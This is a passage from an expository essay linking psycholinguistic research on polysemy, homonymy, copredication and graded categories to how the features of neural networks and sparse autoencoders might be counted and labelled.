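Depending on the account, a speaker stores several meanings for *school*, one small meaning, one large meaning with parts, or no complete meaning. A network could in principle work in any of these ways, with a feature for each sense, a shared feature that other features narrow down, a group of features that are active in different proportions, or a feature for the word that only helps to activate features for concepts. The number of features for *school* would differ in each case, even if the network handled the word equally well.

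### The cost of changing senses

Psychologists have tried to decide between these accounts by measuring how a word's senses affect one another when people read it. This is like counting a unit's meanings by its function, because the evidence comes from effects rather than definitions.

One common method is lexical decision, in which people see a string of letters and say as quickly as possible whether it is a word. In 2002, Jennifer Rodd, Gareth Gaskell and William Marslen-Wilson found that people recognised words with many related senses faster than words with few, but recognised words with unrelated meanings more slowly than words with one meaning. *The effects of contextual diversity on lexical processing*, a recent review, cites a later study with the same pattern. Rodd and colleagues suggested that unrelated meanings have separate representations that compete, whereas related senses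 share one broad representation that is easy to reach.

A year earlier, Devorah Klein and Gregory Murphy had concluded the opposite, that people store related senses separately, with little or no overlap. They showed people pairs of phrases and asked whether each phrase made sense. *The Mental Representation of Polysemy across Word Classes* reports that people were faster and more likely to say yes when both phrases used a word in the same sense, as in *wrapping paper* and *shredded paper*, than when the sense changed, as in *shredded paper* and *daily paper*. Switching between related senses seemed as hard as switching between the meanings of a homonym.

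The tasks may partly explain the difference. People can recognise *paper* as a word without choosing between newspapers and wrapping, but they have to choose one to judge *daily paper*. The examples matter too. A newspaper and a sheet of wrapping paper have little in common. In a later study, Foraker and Murphy suggested that this was why the senses of *paper* behaved like the meanings of a homonym, while the animal and meat senses of words like *chicken* seemed to make each other easier to process.

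In *Making sense of word senses*, Klepousniotou, Titone and Romero (2008) tested this possibility using Klein and Murphy's method. They presented phrases such as *tasty chicken* after a context that suited the intended sense, conflicted with it or was neutral. Comprehension depended on how much a word's senses overlapped. Senses with little overlap behaved more like unrelated meanings, so a single account of how people store polysemous words may not fit them all.

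Brown (2008), in *Polysemy in the Mental Lexicon*, looked at the whole range from one sense to unrelated meanings. In this experiment, 33 people judged whether phrases made sense, including 11 pairs at each of four levels of relatedness. Brown chose the levels using dictionaries and other people's ratings. The results for the second phrase in each pair were:

| Relation between the senses | Example pair | Average response time | Correct answers |
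|---|---|---|---|
| Same | cleaned the shirt, cleaned the cup | 1,056 ms | 96% |
| Closely related | broke the glass, broke the radio | about 1,157 ms | about 91% |
| Distantly related | ran the track, ran the shop | 1,253 ms | 81% |
| Unrelated | banked the plane, banked the money | 1,406 ms | 62% |

(The figures for closely related senses follow from Brown's overall averages.) If people stored every sense separately and treated them all alike, the last three rows should have been similar. Instead, each step away from the original sense made the task harder. Brown suggests that polysemy and homonymy may differ only in degree. But the experiment can't rule out a sharp boundary, because Brown left gaps between the four levels. For example, no pair had an average relatedness rating between 1.3 and 1.8 on a scale of 0 to 3, so a jump there would look like part of the steady trend.

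### What the eyes do

Eye-tracking offers a more natural test, because people simply read. Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner studied sentences in which an ambiguous word comes before the words that make its meaning clear. According to *Processing and Representation of Ambiguous Words in Chinese Reading*, they found that readers sometimes chose the wrong meaning of a homonym and had to revise it, but didn't have this problem with polysemous words. This makes sense if readers have to choose a homonym's meaning immediately but can leave the sense of a polysemous word open.

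Steven Frisson tested this idea with nouns such as *book*, whose abstract sense (the text) is more common than its concrete one (the object). In one experiment people judged phrases, as in Klein and Murphy's study, and changing senses again slowed them down. They took longer to accept *scary book* after *bound book* than after *well-plotted book*. It made no difference which sense was more common, although with homonyms the common meaning is usually easier.

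In a second experiment, Frisson recorded people's eye movements as they read sentences such as "Mary told me that the book was scary", where *book* means the text, and "Mary told me that the book was bound", where it means the object. When nothing earlier in the sentence suggested a sense, readers had no extra difficulty with the less common one. If they had picked the more common sense on reaching *book*, they should have had to correct themselves at *bound*. When an earlier adjective had committed them to one sense, switching to the other was harder, especially from the object to the text.

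Frisson concludes that readers begin with an underspecified meaning that covers all of a word's established senses, and narrow it down if they need to. The eye-movement data fit this well but don't show what the underspecified meaning contains. Falkum and Vicente point out that it could be a thin core, a rich entry or a pointer.

Not every study finds that readers treat polysemous words differently from homonyms. *Applicability and usefulness of pupillometry in the study of lexical access* summarises experiments with 117 Spanish speakers that found no difference between the two in responses or pupil size. *The Truth About Chickens and Bats* reports evidence both for core meanings and for senses that people memorise separately, from a task in which people had to describe pictures without being ambiguous. These mixed results may arise because different kinds of polysemous word work differently.

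### Categories and distances

Most of these experiments test how people store senses, on the assumption that senses are distinct items. Trott and Bergen also considered the possibility that they are not. Each use of a word might have its own position in a continuous space of meaning, and what people call a sense might just be a region where many uses lie close together. Switching from *river bank* to *savings bank* would then be hard only because the two uses are far apart.

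To test this, Trott and Bergen needed to measure distance and sense boundaries separately. They measured distance with BERT, an early transformer language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, by taking the cosine distance between the vectors for two uses of the same word. They took the sense boundaries from Merriam-Webster and the *Oxford English Dictionary*. *Lamb* has the same sense in *marinated lamb* and *roasted lamb*, but a different one in *friendly lamb*.

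In the main experiment, 180 people judged pairs of sentences containing 104 ambiguous words, 30 homonymous and 74 polysemous. If people only consult something like a dictionary, their judgments should depend on whether the two uses of a word share a sense, but not on how far apart the uses are in meaning. If meaning is purely continuous, only that distance should affect their judgments.

Both the boundary between senses and the distance between uses affected people's responses. When the sense stayed the same, people judged the second sentence correctly 89.3% of the time, and their correct answers took 1,068 ms on average. When it changed, they were correct 79.9% of the time and took 1,159 ms. The boundary still had an effect after the analysis controlled for distance, and distance still affected response times, but not accuracy, after it controlled for the boundary. A second experiment with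 187 people gave the same results. People were also slower when two uses within a single sense were further apart, so differences within a sense still had an effect.

Trott and Bergen conclude that people have sense categories, which draw uses of the same sense closer together and push different senses apart, but that these categories sit within a continuous space. They found no additional difference between homonyms and polysemous words, though they accept that this doesn't prove there is none.

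The weak point is the measure of distance. BERT learned from text alone, so human meanings could be continuous but arranged differently from BERT's. The dictionary boundary might then only be capturing information that BERT lacks. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* gives this possibility some support, finding that uses of a word in different senses differed more in their associations with perception and action than uses in the same sense did. A friendly lamb and a marinated one look, feel and smell different, and text may convey only part of that difference.

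### When annotators have to choose

Computer scientists needed to count senses to train and test programs that work out which sense a word has in a sentence. They asked annotators to label thousands of examples, usually with senses from WordNet, which makes very fine distinctions. Brown (2008), in *Choosing Sense Distinctions for WSD*, reports that WordNet separates drawing a knife, drawing a gun, drawing a card from a pack and drawing water from a well, and that researchers came to doubt that such fine senses suited the task.

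Annotators often disagreed about which sense of a word was being used. In a 2004 exercise that used WordNet senses, Benjamin Snyder and Martha Palmer reported agreement of about 72%. The later OntoNotes project merged senses into broader groups, aiming for about 90% agreement. Broader groups also made the task easier for programs. Around 2010, the best ones chose the right WordNet sense 70–80% of the time and the right broader group about 90% of the time.

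Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since people agree more easily when they have fewer options. The OntoNotes figure was also a target, and if editors revise a list of senses until people agree on it, that agreement isn't independent evidence that the senses are the true ones. Still, the comparison shows that annotators mainly have trouble separating closely related uses. They seldom confuse the riverside sense of "bank" with the lender sense, and most of the disagreement disappears when editors stop asking for the finer distinctions.

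Ide and Wilks (2011), in *Making Sense About Sense*, argue that language technology mostly needs distinctions at about the level of homographs, words with the same spelling but unrelated meanings. They make an exception for some related senses that psychological experiments suggest are just as distinct. The word *paper*, which Klein and Murphy studied, looks like such a case. A list that separated only unrelated meanings would be easier to agree on, but it would leave out some differences that readers treat as large.

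In 2009, Katrin Erk, Diana McCarthy and Nicholas Gaylord had annotators rate how well each WordNet sense of a word applied to a particular use, on a scale from 1 to 5, instead of choosing one sense. Annotators often gave high ratings to more than one sense and used the middle of the scale. In a separate task, they rated how similar two uses of a word were, without a list of senses. These results suggest that even careful, well-trained annotators can disagree when they have to choose one sense, because more than one may fit the sentence fairly well.

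In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) looked for similar differences in the language model BERT. They collected ten sentences for each of several hundred words and measured how similar BERT's vectors for the word were across the ten. The vectors were more alike for words with one WordNet sense than for words with several. This was true even when all ten sentences used a polysemous word in the same sense, perhaps because such words appear in more varied contexts during training. BERT's vectors could also help show how easily a word's uses divide into senses. That ease varies from word to word, so a method that assumes a clean division will suit some words much better than others.

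### One entry, one unit?

Researchers can put the riverside and lender senses of *bank* into C with some confidence, because editors, annotators and ordinary readers nearly all separate them. But some cases of homonymy are doubtful. Trott and Bergen found that their two dictionaries differed on whether the meanings of *drill* were related. Brown notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* treats drawing a gun and drawing a picture as related, although most people would see no connection.

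Close senses are a problem even for researchers who follow Zhang and Wang's recommendation to state their grain. Stating the grain was enough for dogs, because people who have decided to count breeds can usually agree on which dogs are greyhounds. WordNet also states a grain when it lists the senses of *draw*, but people can't apply those senses consistently. Two careful researchers could check the same unit against the same list and disagree about whether it had one meaning.

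The one-representation accounts give some support to the defenders of single units. If speakers have one entry that covers both the bird and the meat, then a feature that fires for both senses of *chicken* isn't necessarily a mixture that a better SAE would separate. It may be the network's counterpart to that entry. Such an entry in people wouldn't prove that networks store words the same way, but it would show that a system can use a word well without a separate item for every sense.

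How much this helps depends on what the entry contains. A thin core would suit the defenders best because it would be a single simple meaning, but it has the most trouble with nouns like *rabbit*. A rich entry is one item in memory that holds several kinds of information. A researcher who traced a model's answer to such a unit would not know from that alone whether the model had used its information about birds or about meat.

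Trott and Bergen found that people are slower and less accurate when two uses of a word cross a dictionary sense boundary, even when the distance between the uses can't explain the difference. This suggests that senses are more than an editor's invention. But distance also matters within a single sense, such as the meat sense of *lamb*, which suggests that a sense isn't a single uniform item. A unit that fires whenever *lamb* means meat could therefore track a real category and still miss differences between marinated and roasted lamb that affect how quickly people understand the word.

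## Regular polysemy and words that carry two senses at once

If speakers know that animal names such as *lamb* can also name the meat, they may not need to store a meat sense for each word. A language model that has learned the pattern might not need a separate unit for each sense either.

The linguist Juri Apresjan defined regular polysemy in 1974. In the definition that Falkum and Vicente quote, a word A with meanings a₁ and a₂ has regular polysemy if at least one other word B has meanings b₁ and b₂ that differ from each other in exactly the same way. *Chicken* qualifies because *rabbit* also names an animal and its meat. *Bottle* qualifies because *glass* also names a container and its contents, as in *drink the whole glass*. Artists' names can stand for their works, as in *Proust is on the top shelf* and *Mary owns a Picasso*. The senses in *run a mile*, *run a shop* and *run on gasoline*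 seem peculiar to *run*, which makes its polysemy irregular.

The definition requires only one other word with the same pattern. It even covers a waiter's "the ham sandwich wants his bill", because any dish can stand for the customer who ordered it. Ortega Andrés and Vicente, in *Polysemy and co-predication*, would require the pattern to extend to more than one other word. The definition's other condition, "exactly the same way", is strict. People usually leave the bones when they eat rabbit but not when they eat whitebait. Whether the two words follow the same pattern depends on how precisely someone describes it, so the problem of grain also affects the relations between senses.

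### Making senses by rule

The whitebait example comes from Copestake and Briscoe's *Semi-productive polysemy and sense extension*, which explains these patterns with lexical rules. A lexical rule derives one dictionary entry from another. Their most general rule is called grinding, after an imaginary machine that reduces any object to a substance. It turns a noun for something countable into a noun for the stuff it is made of. For example, after several lorries have run over a rabbit, there is *rabbit* all over the road. A narrower rule applies only to animals and adds that the substance is for eating. Another gives the fur or skin sense of *rabbit*, *mink* and *crocodile*.

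Rules can also apply one after another. The rule that turns a substance into servings, as in *three beers*, can apply to the meat sense of *lamb*, so someone in a restaurant can order *three lambs*. Such rules explain how people understand uses they are unlikely to have stored. Copestake and Briscoe found a corpus sentence about people in Africa eating *mole*, which an English speaker who has never thought of moles as food can understand immediately.

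But the rules also produce senses that speakers avoid. "Sam ate pig" and "Sam likes cow" sound odd because English already has *pork* and *beef*. Linguists call this blocking, and it affects word endings too. *Curious* gives *curiosity*, but *glorious* doesn't give *gloriosity* because English already has *glory*.

Copestake and Briscoe explain blocking through the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should express themselves clearly. If a speaker doesn't use the usual word, hearers look for a reason. Tom Wolfe writes of a crowd tearing into "roast cow", which sounds less appetising than roast beef. In a Terry Pratchett novel, a street seller offers sausages made of "genuine pig", and a wary listener asks whether he means pork. Speakers can still use a blocked sense, but doing so suggests that they feel contempt for the food or that it contains parts of the animal that people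 don't normally call meat.

The rules also generate too many readings. Combined with a rule for calling people by animal names, they give "John saw some lambs" four interpretations, including one about portions of a substance made from lamb-like humans. Copestake and Briscoe suggest that speakers remember how often they have seen each rule applied to each word. In their invented example, *rabbit* has a 0.4 probability of meaning the animal, 0.3 the meat, 0.15 a serving of the meat, 0.1 the fur and 0.05 rabbit stuff in general. This makes strange readings unlikely, but it requires speakers to store part of the list of senses that the rules were meant to replace.

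### Working it out from context

Falkum (2015), in *The how and why of polysemy*, argues that hearers don't need these rules because they can infer the sense from the situation and what they know about rabbits. Someone who asks whether a hamster will bite when it senses *rabbit* on their hands means the smell. A family that discovers *rabbit*, *moose* and *fox* in the garden in winter may have found only tracks. English is unlikely to have a rule for either sense, so hearers must be able to infer them, and Falkum argues that the same ability can supply the meat and fur senses.

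Nunberg (1992) took a position between the two in *Systematic polysemy in lexicology and lexicography*. On this account, one general shift takes a word's meaning from a thing to its substance, and context determines whether that substance is meat or fur. The sentence "Sam both wears and eats rabbit" gives this view some support, since one use of *rabbit* covers both meat and fur.

Inference alone does not easily explain why these patterns have exceptions. English speakers may call orange juice *orange* but seldom call pear juice *pear*, though pear juice is just as easy to imagine. Dutch speakers know that people eat lambs, yet they usually call the meat *lamsvlees*, a compound that includes the word for meat. These look like conventions that people have to learn. The most plausible view is that speakers have a general ability to infer related senses, and that each language makes some of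 them routine. On that view, people can understand *mole* as a meat without having stored that sense.

### Two senses in one use

In copredication, one use of a noun carries two senses at once, as in "the book is interesting but weighs two kilos". In "lunch was delicious but took a long time", *lunch* means both the food and the event. By contrast, Liu (2025) points out in *Polysemy and Philosophy* that "the chicken is chirpy and delicious" sounds like a bad joke. *Chicken* and *book* both have regular polysemy, but *book* allows copredication much more easily.

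City names can combine even more senses. The linguist Noam Chomsky observed that people can call London unhappy, ugly and polluted in one sentence, which seems to describe its inhabitants, its buildings and its air. They can add that someone should destroy it and rebuild it elsewhere, and still think of it as the same city. It is hard to find one thing with all these properties. Chomsky concluded that people use words to refer to things, but words don't refer by themselves. Collins (2023) notes that others think the puzzle only requires an explanation of how it arises, not an overhaul of semantics.

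The senses aren't always distinct. Copestake and Briscoe give a series of descriptions of a book: it is full of metaphorical language, long sentences, spelling mistakes or typographic errors, it has an unreadable font or smudged type, or it is covered with coffee. The first describes the text, the last describes one copy, and some in the middle describe a particular edition. Neighbouring descriptions combine naturally, but it sounds odd to say that a book is "full of metaphorical language and is covered with coffee". Even *chicken* can sometimes cover both its senses. In "Corn-fed and inexpensive chicken is difficult to find", *corn-fed* describes the bird and *inexpensive* describes the meat. The combination works because a chicken's diet affects its meat.

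### What does *book* refer to?

Suppose a shelf holds three copies of *War and Peace* and nothing else. In *What copredication can(not) teach us*, Liebesman and Magidor (2026) point out that "three books are on the shelf" is true if *book* means a copy. But someone who has to write a report on every book there could truthfully say there is only one book on the shelf. That person is counting texts, yet also saying that a text is on a shelf.

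In James Pustejovsky's theory, *book* has a complex type, written *physical object • information*, and each predicate applies to the relevant part. Nicholas Asher has developed this approach, and Molto (2025) describes a version in which *lunch* refers to a "bare particular", an object that has no qualities of its own, not even a number, but that people can think of as food or as an event. This allows two ways of counting. Pustejovsky gives a noun a complex type when both senses are somehow inherent in the thing it names, but Ortega Andrés and Vicente object that this criterion is too vague to show which nouns qualify.

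Other philosophers have proposed that a book is a composite of a volume and a text. It can be both heavy and interesting because the volume is heavy and the text is interesting. But three copies of one text seem to make three composites, so the proposal doesn't explain how there can be only one book on the shelf.

It is also unclear when a composite stops existing. Ortega Andrés and Vicente discuss Riaño, a Spanish village submerged by a dam. The government built a new village beside the lake, but many people refused to move there. If all the inhabitants and the council had settled somewhere else, the original composite would have survived as three different things. People could have said that Riaño was under the lake, that it was the new village on the shore, or that it had moved away.

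Liebesman and Magidor avoid composites by giving *book* just one sense in each copredication, either a copy or a text depending on the context. They argue that the same property can apply to different kinds of object in different ways. For example, a text can be on a shelf because a copy of it is there. This explains the report-writer's count, since *book* can mean a text throughout the sentence.

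This versatility is hard to limit. "Lunch, which occurred on Tuesday, was delicious" is fine, but "the sandwich occurred on Tuesday" isn't. If food can occur on Tuesday by being part of a meal, the sandwich should be able to as well. Liebesman and Magidor say that any account must explain this contrast and that theirs does. Even so, much of the explanation has to come from the limits on which properties can extend to which objects.

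Ortega Andrés and Vicente explain copredication through psychology instead. They propose that *school* gives access to a body of connected knowledge. A school is an institution for education, so it normally needs a building, teachers, pupils, rules and a timetable. Because these aspects depend on one another, activating one also activates the others, and choosing one sense doesn't suppress the rest. Each predicate can then select the sense it needs, so the explanation doesn't require a single object that is both a building and a group of people.

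Liu tests this account with a pair of sentences:

- The school caught fire when celebrating students' graduation.
- The school caught fire when visiting the museum.

Both sentences use *school* for the building and for the people in it, but only the first sounds natural. If activating the two senses together were enough, both sentences should work. The difference seems to lie in the scenes they describe. Pupils and teachers often celebrate in the school building, but they have to leave it to visit a museum. Liu suggests that readers form something like a perceptual simulation of what they read, and that a sentence sounds wrong when its parts require conflicting simulations. *Copredication in Context* also uses cognition, in this case the brain's predictions, to explain why similar copredications differ in acceptability.

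A list of which pairs of senses can combine would therefore not be enough to predict which sentences work. To judge the two sentences as people do, a language model would need not only a feature for each sense but also a representation of how the building and the people were related in each scene.

### Thirty animals and one food unit

Copredication is compatible with monosemantic units because an SAE can represent a single token with several active features. Regular polysemy raises a different question, which is whether a model needs a separate unit for every sense.

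Suppose a model has to handle 30 animal names, each of which can mean the animal or its meat. It could use a separate unit for each sense, such as one for the bird *chicken* and another for chicken meat, which would take 60 units. Or it could use one unit for each kind of animal and a single shared food unit, which would take 31. A chicken in a yard would then activate only the chicken unit, while chicken on a plate would activate both the chicken unit and the food unit.

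More generally, for *n* animals and *k* additional senses such as meat and fur:

$$\text{Listing: } n(k+1)\qquad\qquad \text{Sharing: } n+k$$

Adding a fur sense for all thirty animals raises the first total from 60 to 90, but the second only from 31 to 32. Sharing also makes new uses easier to represent. A model with a unit for moles could combine it with the food unit the first time it processed a sentence about someone eating mole, whereas a model with a separate unit for each sense would need a new one.

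The 31 units don't account for blocking. When the cow and food units are active together, the model should usually write *beef*. It has to store this fact somewhere, possibly in the connections between those units and its output, so the saving in units doesn't measure everything the model has to learn.

In the shared design, the chicken unit fires for both the bird and the meat. It always contributes the same information, which animal is involved, and the food unit supplies the difference. A researcher who found both farmyards and recipes among the passages that activated the chicken unit might call it polysemantic, even though it represents one concept reused in both senses. No one has identified a similar common contribution for the neuron that fires for cats and cars.

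Either design could meet Zhang and Wang's definition, depending on what their set of concepts, C, contains. If C lists the bird and its meat separately, the 60-unit design passes and the shared design fails, because both concepts depend on the chicken unit. If C instead lists thirty kinds of animal plus food, the shared design passes and the 60-unit design fails, because each meat unit stands for both an animal and food. To count chicken meat as a concept and still accept the shared design, a researcher has to let two units represent one concept together, which Zhang and Wang's one-to-one ideal doesn't allow.

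Those who doubt that there is a natural list of concepts would say that neither design has the uniquely correct set, because facts about chickens don't determine whether chicken meat is a simple concept or a compound. They could accept that a particular model uses one of the designs but would have good reason to doubt that an SAE would show which. Chicken meat resembles the blue square in their example of coloured shapes. A large SAE might lower its sparsity penalty by learning 60 features for a model that uses 31.

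If we count concepts by function, both designs can be monosemantic. The separate units in the 60-unit design are monosemantic if each does one job. The shared chicken unit is monosemantic if it always gives later layers the same information, namely which animal is involved, since the food unit already distinguishes the animal in the yard from the meat on the plate. However, Tigges and colleagues' method for clustering a neuron's firings might still find two modes in the chicken unit if different later neurons used its output in each context.

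Function is the better guide here because a researcher can choose a C to suit either design, but only experiments on the model can show which one it uses.

### Regular patterns in language models

Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, compared human judgments of regular polysemy with an earlier generation of models, including BERT. They wrote short sentences for 28 nouns, such as *lamb*, *lunch*, *newspaper* and *school*. Some people rated how similar a noun's meaning was in two sentences. Others rated how acceptable it was to combine the two descriptions in one sentence, which tested copredication directly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings were:

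| Relation between the two uses | Similarity of meaning | Acceptability when combined |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Related senses | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated meanings | 0.17 | 0.41 |

People therefore treated copredication as more or less acceptable, rather than simply possible or impossible. The similarity of BERT Large's vectors for the nouns had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings of similarity and 0.55 with those of acceptability. (BERT Large is the bigger of the two versions they tested.)

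If a model has learned a regular pattern, it should treat words that share the pattern alike. Haber and Poesio tested this by checking whether the similarities between one word's senses correlated with those between another word's corresponding senses. For *newspaper* and *magazine*, which can both mean an object, its contents or an organisation, the correlation was 0.89 in people's similarity ratings and 0.65 in BERT Large, though the BERT Large result fell just short of statistical significance. Across all the patterns, the correlation was 0.53 for people and 0.27 for BERT Large, so the model treated words with the same pattern much less consistently than people did.

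It also handled some patterns better than others. When Haber and Poesio grouped its vectors by similarity, the groups generally separated animals from meat and food from events. But the groups were consistently wrong for words like *beer* and *wine*, which can mean a drink or the glass that holds it. People have no trouble with these words. Ortega Andrés and Vicente give "the beer Susan was drinking fell out of her hands" as an acceptable copredication, although the sentence sounds less natural with *bottle* in place of *beer*.

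These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable than BERT. They also don't show whether BERT's vectors for *chicken* separated birds from meat because it had a unit for each, or because a shared food unit was active only for the meat.

A closer test would compare the change from animal to meat across several words. If a shared food unit produces the change, it should have roughly the same direction for each animal. Writing *v* for the model's average vector for a word used in one sense:

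$$v_{\text{chicken, meat}}-v_{\text{chicken, bird}}\;\approx\; v_{\text{lamb, meat}}-v_{\text{lamb, animal}}$$

A model with separate, unrelated directions for each meat sense would not be expected to show this match. A match could still have another cause, since words like *roasted* may add the same information about cooking to the vector of any nearby noun. Researchers would therefore also need to intervene, for example by activating the supposed food feature on *mole* and checking whether the model begins to treat the mole as something to eat.

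The SAE experiments on splitting, absorption and random seeds didn't test regular patterns or copredication, so they don't show which design a model uses. A test of copredication would also have to look beyond the noun if the model processes text from left to right. Haber and Poesio had to leave out GPT-2, which works this way, because their sentences began with the noun and its vector was the same whatever came next. In "the book is interesting but weighs two kilos", such a model processes *book* before either description, so a researcher looking for features for the text and the object would have to examine *interesting*, *weighs* and the words after them, as well as *book*.

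## Graded membership and chains of related uses

A shared food unit, if a model has one, should be active for chicken in a stew and inactive for a chicken in a yard. It is harder to say what it should do for chewing gum, cough syrup or a live oyster on a plate. People hesitate over these cases. Since the 1970s, many psychologists have argued that category membership is graded, meaning that some things belong to a category more fully than others. If they are right, researchers could agree on a list of concepts and still not know where each one ends.

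### Good and poor examples

Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well things fit their idea or image of a category. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, explained the task to participants by comparing it with colours. An orange-red is still red but a poorer example than a true red, just as a Pekinese is a less "doggy" dog than a retriever. Such ratings predict other behaviour. According to *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality*, people categorise typical members faster and more consistently than atypical ones.

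Rosch and Mervis asked what makes a member of a category typical. They started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word covers need not all have something in common, but may resemble one another in overlapping ways, like the members of a family. If letters stand for attributes, the members of a category might be AB, BC, CD and DE. Each shares an attribute with the next, but AB and DE share none.

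They tested this on furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing, with 20 items in each category. Four hundred students had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, and 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed obvious errors and filled in obvious omissions. Writing *A*(*x*) for the attributes of item *x*, and *n*ₐ for the number of items in the category that have attribute *a*, the family resemblance score of an item is:

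$$F(x)=\sum_{a\in A(x)} n_a$$

In the example with letters, B, C and D each appear in two items, while A and E appear in one. The middle items, BC and CD, score 4 and the outer items, AB and DE, score 3, so the middle items should seem more typical.

The real categories behaved this way. Within each one, the correlation between the ranking by family resemblance and the ranking by typicality was between 0.84 and 0.94. Four categories had just one attribute that was true of all 20 items, and the other two had none. Even a universal attribute could be unhelpful, like "you eat it" for fruit. But the most typical members had a lot in common:

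| Category | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 36 | 2 |
| Clothing | 21 | 0 |
| Fruit | 16 | 0 |
| Furniture | 13 | 2 |
| Weapon | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 3 | 0 |

Rosch and Mervis thought this explained why people wrongly believe that all the members of a category must share many attributes. People who heard about the results generally insisted on this, even when they couldn't name one such attribute without a counterexample. For vehicles, they were probably thinking of cars, trucks and buses, and forgetting about skates and elevators.

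The same illusion could easily mislead interpretability researchers. They often label a unit by reading the passages that activate it most strongly; Zhang and Wang's method, for example, uses the top 20. If more typical inputs activate the unit more strongly, those passages will resemble one another far more than the unit's other inputs do, and the label will make the unit look more uniform than it is.

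These correlations can't show that shared attributes cause typicality, because people already knew the categories. Rosch and Mervis therefore also invented categories of letter strings. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category tended to be easier to learn, quicker to identify and rated more typical.

### Borderline cases

A poor example of a category can still be a full member of it. A penguin is an atypical bird, but nobody doubts that it is a bird. So researchers have to ask about membership directly to find out whether categories have clear boundaries.

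McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs, such as *apple* and *fruit*, and asked them in two separate sessions whether the first belonged to the second. The students agreed with one another that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about less clear cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, and often changed their own answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear line between members and non-members.

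In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed their data and found that typicality was a good guide to how likely people were to accept an item as a member. People seemed to compare each item's similarity to the category with a threshold. Some systematic exceptions arose because people didn't know an item well, and others because an item's association with the category affected how typical it seemed without making it a member.

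This kind of disagreement could arise even if everyone's concept were sharp, because people might put the boundary in different places and the average would still look gradual. McCloskey and Glucksberg's data give this idea some support, since people's two sets of answers matched each other considerably better than they matched other people's. Differences between people don't explain why individuals changed their minds, but the lack of a stated purpose might. Someone could count a television as furniture when designing the look of a living room but not when planning where to put electrical outlets. Without a purpose, people may choose one of several sharp concepts more or less at random.

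Whichever explanation is right, it makes a unit harder to check against labelled examples. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a feature for deception misses any cases. Annotators will probably agree about forged invoices, but they may disagree about flattery or a misleadingly cheerful letter of reference, and may change their own answers a month later. In these disputed cases, a mismatch between the feature and the labels is only weak evidence that the feature is faulty.

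### Why some odd numbers seem odder than others

The best-known objection to this research is about what the ratings measure. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated two of Rosch's experiments with sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables, and added four categories that seem to have exact definitions: odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. People rated some members of the well-defined categories as better examples than others, just as they did for fruit. They were also faster to confirm that the better examples belonged to the category.

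*Prototype theory and the importance of literary form for moral imagination* reports that people considered 2, 4, 8 and 1,000 much "evener" than 34 or 106, although all six are divisible by 2.

Graded ratings don't show that membership is graded, or even that people think it is. Armstrong and colleagues asked a new group whether membership of each category was a matter of degree, then had the same people rate examples. The group judged that odd numbers were well defined, but still rated some as better examples than others.

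Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a concept may have two parts, a core that determines what belongs and a quicker procedure for recognising members. The core of *odd number* would be a rule about division, while the recognition procedure might favour small, familiar numbers. They doubted, though, that lists of attributes could describe mental categories in general. *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account* considers instead whether the mind represents evenness itself as a matter of degree, even though it isn't one in mathematics. The two accounts differ on where the gradation is, but on either, a person can know the exact rule and still find 8 a better even number than 106.

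In networks, too, graded activation doesn't necessarily mean graded membership. If a unit for odd numbers fired more strongly on 3 than on 447, the difference might only reflect how common each number is in the training data. A researcher could test this by having the model classify both numbers and by changing the unit's activation to see whether that affects the answers. If the model classifies both as odd with equal confidence, and reducing the activation on 3 to the level for 447 makes no difference, then the strength of the activation doesn't represent a degree of oddness.

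### The many uses of *over*

Family resemblance can also hold among the uses of a single word. George Lakoff, working with Brugman, treated *over* as a radial category, in which other senses are linked to a central one directly or through intermediate steps. Their central sense was roughly "above and across", as in *the plane flew over the field*. Without the movement, it is close to the sense in *the lamp hangs over the table*. Another sense keeps only the end of the path, as in *the family lives over the border*, where the family is on the far side of something a traveller would have to cross. In *the concert is over*, the path runs through time and the concert has reached the end of it.

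Lakoff claimed that speakers couldn't have predicted these uses from the central one, though each makes sense to someone who knows the central use. Falkum and Vicente similarly say that such chains usually start from an embodied sense, which extends to new areas of meaning in "semi-predictable ways". This puts *over* between *chicken*, whose meat sense follows a pattern that other words share, and *bank*, whose two meanings speakers simply have to learn.

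A chain makes it hard to say how many senses a word has, because people could divide it at any link or at none. It also gives linguists a lot of freedom in deciding which uses to separate. For example, a plane that flies over a hill doesn't touch it, but a person who walks over a hill does, and Lakoff's full analysis of "over" treats these as different uses. Anyone who knows about planes and walking could work out the difference without having stored it. If so, Lakoff may have committed the polysemy fallacy of treating such differences as separate senses, which the linguist Dominiek Sandra has warned against.

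In 1995, Dominiek Sandra and Sally Rice asked whether these networks reflect the mind of the linguist who draws them or the minds of the people who use the words. Two linguists can draw different networks from the same sentences, and the sentences don't show which one speakers have in memory, if they have either. A word's history doesn't settle this either, because speakers can forget how meanings were once linked, as they have with the two words *bank*.

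Experiments on reading could in principle help, but most of them measure how much one sense affects another, not which senses are linked. Brown found that people take longer to judge a phrase when a verb moves further from its earlier sense. This fits a chain, but it also fits senses scattered in a continuous space with no links. To find evidence of a chain, researchers would need to compare pairs of uses that people consider equally similar, where only some of the pairs are neighbours in the proposed network. If neighbours made each other easier to understand and the other pairs didn't, speakers would probably have something like the linguists' links.

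### When an explanation holds a category together

Resemblance is also a vague notion, since any two things resemble each other in countless ways, as Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out in 1985. A plum and a lawnmower, for instance, both weigh less than a tonne, and neither can hear well. Murphy and Medin argued that people's explanations of the world determine which similarities count.

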